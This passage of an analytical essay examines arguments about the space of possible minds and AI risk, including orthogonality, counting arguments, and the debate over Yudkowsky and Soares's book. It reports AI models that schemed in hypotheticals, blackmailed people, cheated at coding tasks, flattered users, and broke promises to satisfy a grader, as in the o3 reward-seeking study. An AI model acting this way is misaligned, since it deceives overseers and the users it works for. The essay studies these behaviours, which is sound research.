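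Burnell and colleagues replace the single scale with a profile. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and would test AI systems and a broad sample of adults on the same tasks. A system's score for each faculty would be the percentage of people it outperformed, so it could be in the 99th percentile for reasoning and the 30th for learning. This amounts to a usable, ten-axis version of Havel's space. But these scores cannot measure how far a system exceeds the best human, and faculties taken from research on humans may leave out abilities that no human has. Good tests are also scarce for several faculties, including attention and learning.

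The upload exposes a problem with linking free will to unpredictability. Anyone with a second copy in the same state could predict what the first would do by giving the copy the same inputs. Yampolskiy accepts that two minds able to predict each other perfectly would have no free will. Yet the original person might think in exactly the same way and still count as free, merely because nobody had a copy to consult. A similar problem arises with the agent, because the software that runs a language model often adds randomness to its choice of words. Switching this off would make the agent more predictable and so, by this definition, less free.

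### Plotting systems that exist

The three charts that Solé and colleagues made from real systems are morphospaces, the biological term for maps of possible forms. The empty regions of such a map are as interesting as the full ones.

Solé and colleagues' chart of systems without brains includes organoids, small clumps of tissue grown from cells to resemble an organ. Brain organoids usually stay poorly organized in uniform surroundings, but they can develop layers like those of the cerebral cortex if a chip keeps fluid flowing around them. The surroundings can bring out a form that the cells' genes do not specify on their own. Solé and colleagues infer that many of the chart's empty regions contain designs that nobody has built yet, and that combining living tissue with engineered surroundings may be a way to build them.

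The second chart ranks systems, including animals and AI programs, by computational complexity, the complexity of interactions between agents, and individual agency. Ant colonies rank high for interaction although each ant is fairly simple, while individual honeybees learn and remember more. Artificial systems cluster where computation is high and agency is low, with a large gap between them and animals.

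"Agency" here means a system's capacity to keep itself in existence by managing its interactions with its surroundings. Solé and colleagues also propose a formula for it. V measures how far a system is from breaking down, and π is its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. J(π) is the total V the system can expect over a given period if it follows π. Its agency is |∂J/∂π|, the rate at which J changes as the policy changes.

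As a simplified example, suppose V is 1 on each day that an animal is alive and 0 after it dies. If the animal looks for water, its expected total over ten days is 10. If it sits still, it dies after three days and the total is 3. Its choices make a large difference, so it has high agency. A chatbot whose owner keeps it running whatever it writes gets 10 under any policy, so its agency is zero.

The gap between animals and machines therefore comes partly from the definition. People can pause, copy and restart a program, so its survival rarely depends on what it does. The formula also measures a system's surroundings, so a pet whose owner brings it water would have less agency than a wild animal with an identical brain. Low agency in this sense does not show that AI systems are bad at planning or pursuing goals.

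The third chart divides pairs of a person and an AI into three groups. In an instrumental pair, the person stays in charge of a simple tool, such as a robot vacuum cleaner. In a cooperative pair, both are capable but only loosely connected, as when someone uses a language model as a collaborator. In an integrated pair, the two are so closely connected that they share perception and decisions. The same agent can belong to different groups depending on who uses it and how, whereas Yampolskiy's features all describe one mind at a time.

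Solé and colleagues are inconsistent about the dimensions of this chart. Their text lists the AI's complexity, the depth of the exchange and the person's control over the interaction, but the caption replaces control with the person's own cognitive complexity. This matters for the "humanbot", one of their main examples, in which a person becomes so attached to a chatbot that it reinforces their delusions. They stress that this can happen to people of normal ability who have lost control of the interaction. A chart with the caption's dimensions could not distinguish such a person from one who uses the same chatbot safely.

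A chart can still help readers test ideas about which minds are possible, because it shows gaps. Kelly's list contains only the minds he thought of and doesn't show which ones are missing. When a region of a chart is empty, readers can ask whether anything could exist there, and one working example is enough to show that something can. On the third chart, the region for complex AI with rich use of language was mostly empty until large language models filled it, so the earlier gap reflected the limits of engineering at the time.

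Researchers can also build hybrids to find out why systems fall where they do in a classification. Solé and colleagues describe experiments in which robots that imitated insects' signals joined groups of living insects. The mixed groups reached collective decisions in the same way as insect-only groups, and the robots could influence the outcome even when outnumbered. This suggests that such decisions depend on how the members interact, not on what they are made of.

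In a similar experiment on the agency gap, someone could build a program that keeps running only if it earns enough to pay for its computer, then see whether it learns to maintain itself. If it did, the low agency of current AI would seem to result from how people choose to run these systems.

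## Judging AI risk arguments that rest on the range of possible minds

Writers on AI risk draw three arguments from the space of possible minds. One is that an AI need not resemble a person, so nobody can assume its values will be good. Another is Yudkowsky's warning against claims about every possible mind. The boldest is that most possible minds are inhuman, so the AI that people build will probably be inhuman too.

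### Intelligence without good values

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. This contradicts people's common assumption that any sufficiently intelligent mind would come to share their basic values. A chess program, for example, scores positions and searches for moves that lead to high scores. If a programmer reversed the sign of the score, the same program would search just as hard for ways to lose.

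Chess also shows that a machine can do skilled work without a person's motives. Garry Kasparov said in 1989 that no machine would ever beat him. In 1996 IBM's Deep Blue stunned him with a pawn sacrifice that he thought wonderfully human, and a year later it beat him in a match. It found such moves by searching huge numbers of positions, without loving chess or wanting to prove itself. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell this story in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They also reject an argument on their own side, that AIs will turn on people out of resentment at unpaid work, because it assumes humanlike emotions just as much as the hope that AIs will be kind does.

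The orthogonality thesis is about which minds could exist, but some of them may be much harder to build than others. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), the AI researcher Quentin Pope argues that current training methods instil a behaviour more easily when there are more examples of it. Yudkowsky had discussed an AI whose task is to copy a strawberry cell for cell without destroying the world. Nobody has done this, so an AI has no examples to learn from, but it has many examples of people acting on ordinary human values.

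Pope's point is compatible with the thesis. Intelligence alone still doesn't show that an AI is safe, and the thesis gives no estimate of how likely bad values are.

### Claims about every possible mind

Yudkowsky bases his warning on minds that can be described in a trillion bits or fewer. There are roughly 2<sup>1,000,000,000,000</sup> such descriptions. He argues that a claim about all of these minds has that many chances to be false, while a claim that at least one of them has some property has that many chances to be true. Arbital's version uses a billion yes-or-no design choices, which give at least 2<sup>1,000,000,000</sup> minds.

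Some claims hold for every mind, however many minds are possible, so a larger number of possible minds does not by itself make a claim about all of them more likely to be false. For example, if minds are programs, no mind can work out for every program whether it will finish, because Turing proved that no program can. The warning applies to claims without that kind of support, such as "no intelligent being would want that", which usually rest on what the speaker would want.

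A single capable AI that solved crosswords and switched itself off on request would refute the claim that all AIs are dangerous. Yampolskiy's view that people could not control an AI far more intelligent than themselves is also a claim about every such AI. He needs an argument that covers all their possible designs, which is harder to provide because the space of possible minds is so large.

The Arbital article allows claims about what most minds are like. It adds that if most designs have some unwelcome property, people may still find an unusual design without it. That is a reason to look for a safe design, although people could know that one exists without knowing how to build it.

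### Whether most possible minds are inhuman

Yampolskiy ends by predicting that intellectology will show most possible minds to be inhuman. He bases this on relative size, estimating that about 100 billion humans have ever lived and calling their minds a "small constant size subset" of an infinite space.

This argument compares actual humans with possible minds. To be fair, it should compare possible human-like minds with all possible minds, and Yampolskiy's favourite-number proof gives infinitely many human-like ones. He could answer that a human brain has limited memory and can hold only finitely many favourite numbers. But a person with extra memory and no other changes would still have human values, which matter more to the risk than memory does.

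When both groups are infinite, "most" has no fixed meaning. If the human-like minds are labeled H1, H2, H3 and so on, and the others N1, N2, N3 and so on, each of the following lists contains every mind exactly once.

| Order of the list | Share of human-like minds |
|---|---|
| H1, N1 to N9, H2, N10 to N18, ... | 10% |
| H1 to H9, N1, H10 to H18, N2, ... | 90% |

Anyone who thinks an inhuman mind is likely therefore needs a probability distribution over minds, which gives the probability that each possible mind is the one produced. The distribution cannot give every mind the same probability, because there are infinitely many of them. If that probability were above zero, however small, the total would exceed 100%, and if it were zero, the total would be zero.

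So the rule has to favour some minds, and the answer depends on which ones. If the first mind on a list has a probability of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, human-like minds have a total probability of just over 50% on the first list and 99.9% on the second.

Physical limits might make the number of possible minds finite, so that "most minds" would have a meaning. Which minds made up the majority would still depend on what counts as a separate mind. A design with 1,000 spare bits of memory has 2<sup>1,000</sup> versions that differ only in the contents of those bits, so a simple count would give the most weight to the designs with the most unused memory.

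*Artificial Fun* contains a similar inference about intelligence. Because human minds can carry out only a limited number of cognitive algorithms, Ziesche and Yampolskiy conclude that most possible minds are more intelligent than human ones. But the favourite-number trick also produces infinitely many minds less intelligent than people, and the same reordering could make the more intelligent minds 10% of the list or 90%.

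### What people are likely to build

Most objections to these arguments target the idea that Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy share, rather than Yampolskiy's paper. Pope, for example, was answering a podcast interview in which Yudkowsky described the space of minds as a giant sphere with all humans in one tiny corner. Yudkowsky compared people to cars of the same make and model in slightly different colours.

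Pope finds the sphere misleading because the powerful minds that people could soon build would occupy only a few thin strands of it. Few learning methods work well, and those that do resemble the brain's. Both current AI systems and brains learn mostly by prediction and less by reinforcement learning, in which rewards strengthen the behaviour that led to them. Developers also use a narrow range of training data, mainly human writing, much of it from one collection of web pages called Common Crawl, so Pope expects the models to be more human than the size of the whole space suggests.

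He supports this with experiments on neural networks. In one, researchers trained an image classifier by adjusting only 40 parameters, although the network has nearly 30 million, so every network this method could produce lies in a region with at most 40 dimensions. In another, researchers joined parts of models from separate training runs, which suggests that similar training leads to similar internal workings.

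*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports a comparable result for newer systems. When reinforcement learning improves a model's reasoning, most of the improvement comes from a "rank-1" part of the change to the model's weights. A rank-1 change is the simplest kind of change to a table of numbers. If the table has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, a rank-1 change can be described with 2,000 numbers, while describing any possible change takes a million. According to the published version, the rank-1 part also grows so steadily that its early course predicts its later one, a pattern that held across 13 language models and 10 training algorithms.

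Forty dimensions still allow many different minds. Ten settings for each would give 10<sup>40</sup> combinations, and a single dimension could run from honest to dishonest. These experiments also measured image recognition, reasoning and internal similarity, which don't reveal a system's goals. Two models could share a concept of honesty but differ in whether they act on it.

Pope's evidence is enough to rule out inferring what the minds we build will probably be like from what most possible minds are like. It doesn't show that the minds we build will be safe, and Pope himself put the chance of doom at around 5%.

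### Counting an AI's possible goals

A counting argument treats an outcome as likely because most possibilities have it. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith used one in a report on scheming, which is when an AI hides its real goals during training so that it can gain power later. In his argument, an AI that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to score well in training, while a schemer can have almost any goal, because good behaviour during training helps it pursue nearly all of them later. There are therefore "more" possible schemers, so other things being equal, training should produce one.

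Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer with a parody about overfitting. A network overfits when it matches its training examples without learning the rule behind them. Such a network can treat new examples in almost any way, whereas learning the rule would restrict it. Carlsmith's reasoning would therefore imply that nearly every network overfits.

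They work this out for adding two numbers of up to four digits, which has 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers. A network could get all 992 of its training problems right and still answer the others in about 10<sup>430,096,561</sup> different ways, only one of which is right every time. Yet real networks learn to solve addition problems they have never seen.

Networks can overfit. Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded some networks for failing on extra examples, and these networks were almost perfect on the training data but no better than chance on new data. They were often close to the good networks that ordinary training finds, so something about ordinary training makes it avoid the bad ones.

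Belrose and Pope say the counting argument fails because it relies on the principle of indifference, which treats outcomes as equally likely when there is no known reason to favour any of them. The principle works for the six faces of a die because manufacturers make dice to land on each face equally often. Applying it to every angle at which a die could come to rest would imply that dice usually end up balanced on an edge or a corner. They conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

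Carlsmith replied with a story about Bob, who went to a restaurant in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Knowing nothing else, most people would guess that he ate Chinese food. Bob also recently played golf, although the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Counting would have failed to predict his hobby, but that is little evidence about his taste in food. Carlsmith argued that, similarly, the fact that training avoids overfitting doesn't show that it avoids scheming. Someone would have to identify what training favours and show that schemers lack it.

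He is right that the failure of one counting argument doesn't settle every other case. But the restaurant example works partly because a city has many Chinese restaurants only if many people eat in them, so the count is evidence of what diners choose. Nothing similar connects the number of goals someone can imagine to the goals that training produces. Carlsmith conceded that his argument was not rigorous, and said good evidence about what training favours could quickly outweigh it.

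Training may favour simplicity. Commenters on the essay pointed out that simple functions correspond to more settings of a network's parameters than complicated ones, so one can correctly predict that networks will generalize by counting settings. They disagreed about what this implies for goals. One mentioned a program that Langosco and colleagues trained to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. The program learned to run to the right instead. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed the problem, although countless stranger rules would also have fitted the new examples.

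That remedy works only if the wrong goal causes a visible mistake. A competent schemer would collect every coin during training, wherever it lay, so there would be no mistake to correct. But scheming also requires extra planning, and Carlsmith thinks this lowers the chance of scheming more than the simplicity of a schemer's goals raises it.

### The dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

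Yudkowsky and Soares give their version of the argument in another of the book's online supplements. An AI that has learned to paint a barn red might like moving its arm smoothly, seeing bright colours or getting approving looks from its owner, rather than care about red barns. All these preferences produce the same red barn in training, but they could lead to very different behaviour in a more intelligent AI with more control over its surroundings.

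Yudkowsky and Soares's main precedent is human evolution. Natural selection "trained" people to reproduce, yet few people rush to donate to sperm and egg banks. In an online poll, they asked whether people would pay $1 for a million children around the world to be born with one of their chromosomes. Genetically, this would equal having about 21,739 children. Of more than 1,500 respondents, 48.9% said no. Yudkowsky and Soares warn against taking the poll too seriously, since the offer came from a "shady superbeing" and Yudkowsky's followers are an unusual sample.

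Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reject the precedent. The three co-founded Mechanize, which critics accuse of helping to bring about the disaster the book predicts. They argue that evolution can change only genes, which shape a person's motives indirectly, while AI training adjusts every parameter of the network that produces the behaviour. They compare training to a child's upbringing. A child who grows up where everyone considers lending money at interest immoral will very probably come to agree.

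The two sides also interpret AI misbehaviour differently. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs steer in "alien directions" that mostly coincide with being helpful. Their examples include AI models that blackmailed people, cheated at coding tasks, flattered users or praised Hitler. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are all human failings, so they are better evidence of human drives than of alien ones. This is a fair objection to the word "alien", but a very powerful AI with ordinary human vices could still do enormous harm.

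Barnett and colleagues also mock the claim that most goals compatible with friendly behaviour would end badly. They write that most conceivable motives for bringing cookies to the office may be sinister too, but that without specific evidence nobody suspects a colleague who does so of trying to poison everyone. People trust colleagues, though, because they know a lot about human beings, and the orthogonality thesis is a reason not to extend that trust to AI. Trust in AI has to rest on experience with AI systems instead. People now have plenty of that experience, but none with an AI able to overpower humanity.

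Yudkowsky and Soares accept that training on human data makes a difference, but in a supplement on the subject they say it "doesn't help much". They point out that monkeys at typewriters are much more likely to produce the first act of *Hamlet* than all of Shakespeare, but would still almost certainly produce neither. The comparison assumes that the target is tiny and that training gets near it only by luck, which their critics dispute.

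In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith takes a position between the two sides. He notes that models learn what people mean by "honesty" and "helpfulness" early in training, which makes these concepts more likely to shape their motives. Evolution, by contrast, could not have made humans want genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it until recently. He still thinks it quite plausible that current AIs have strange motives.

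Carlsmith doubts that strangeness alone would be fatal. Image classifiers make mistakes that no person would make, yet they are reliable enough for many uses. An AI with odd motives could likewise be safe if it followed instructions and refused every opportunity to seize power, even if it did not want exactly the future that people want. But he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on such refusals from an AI more intelligent than people, and he thinks strange motives would make its behaviour in new situations harder to predict.

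### What training selects

Researchers have begun to measure which motives training favours. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies reward-seeking, in which a model aims for whatever it believes will be rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its work. As long as the grader rewards what developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically.

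To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues gave two copies of the same model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other on documents with the two preferences reversed. They used training documents because the model might have disbelieved a preference stated in the instructions or recognized a test. Then they gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

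The models were snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities, with no safety training. An early snapshot broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late snapshot, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

A wider set of 14 coding tests used harmless matters of style, such as whether to write double quotation marks. The grader's supposed preferences again gained influence on average as training went on. The results changed much less when the documents gave conflicting preferences for other parties, such as users and developers. Højmark and colleagues also tested versions of gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, that had already learned to cheat on tests. These versions shifted towards the grader's preference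 by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

These results support Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that good behaviour in training can come from a motive the developers didn't intend. They don't show that the motive is alien, since students who study only for the exam have a similar one. They also don't show scheming, because the test cannot distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal.

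*Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to explain why reward-seeking might spread. Suppose that training includes 100 kinds of task, each with a habit that earns rewards only on that kind. Working out what the grader rewards can earn them on all 100. More varied training therefore favours reward-seeking, even if it is rare at the start. In the model, each tenfold drop in its starting probability requires roughly the same proportional increase in variety for it to win. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, van der Weij and colleagues similarly predict that more varied training will favour strategies that work across many environments, even with the same amount of computing power.

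The starting point of training also matters. In *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, the research group Geodesic describes a "rich-get-richer" pattern in reinforcement learning, where a behaviour that is already common has more opportunities to earn rewards and so becomes more common still. Learning from human text first could therefore give human-like behaviour a lead, which later training might strengthen or reverse. Both toy models leave out most of what happens in real training, but they address how one mind rather than another comes to exist, which a count of possible minds does not.

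Shanahan has proposed building human-like AI on purpose. If developers can't rely on luck to reach the human part of the space, they can aim for it, and people would probably find the result easier to predict. The o3 results suggest that training on human text alone would not be enough, because the model became more reward-seeking after it had already learned from such text. Developers would also have to decide which human traits to copy, since people also blackmail and flatter each other.
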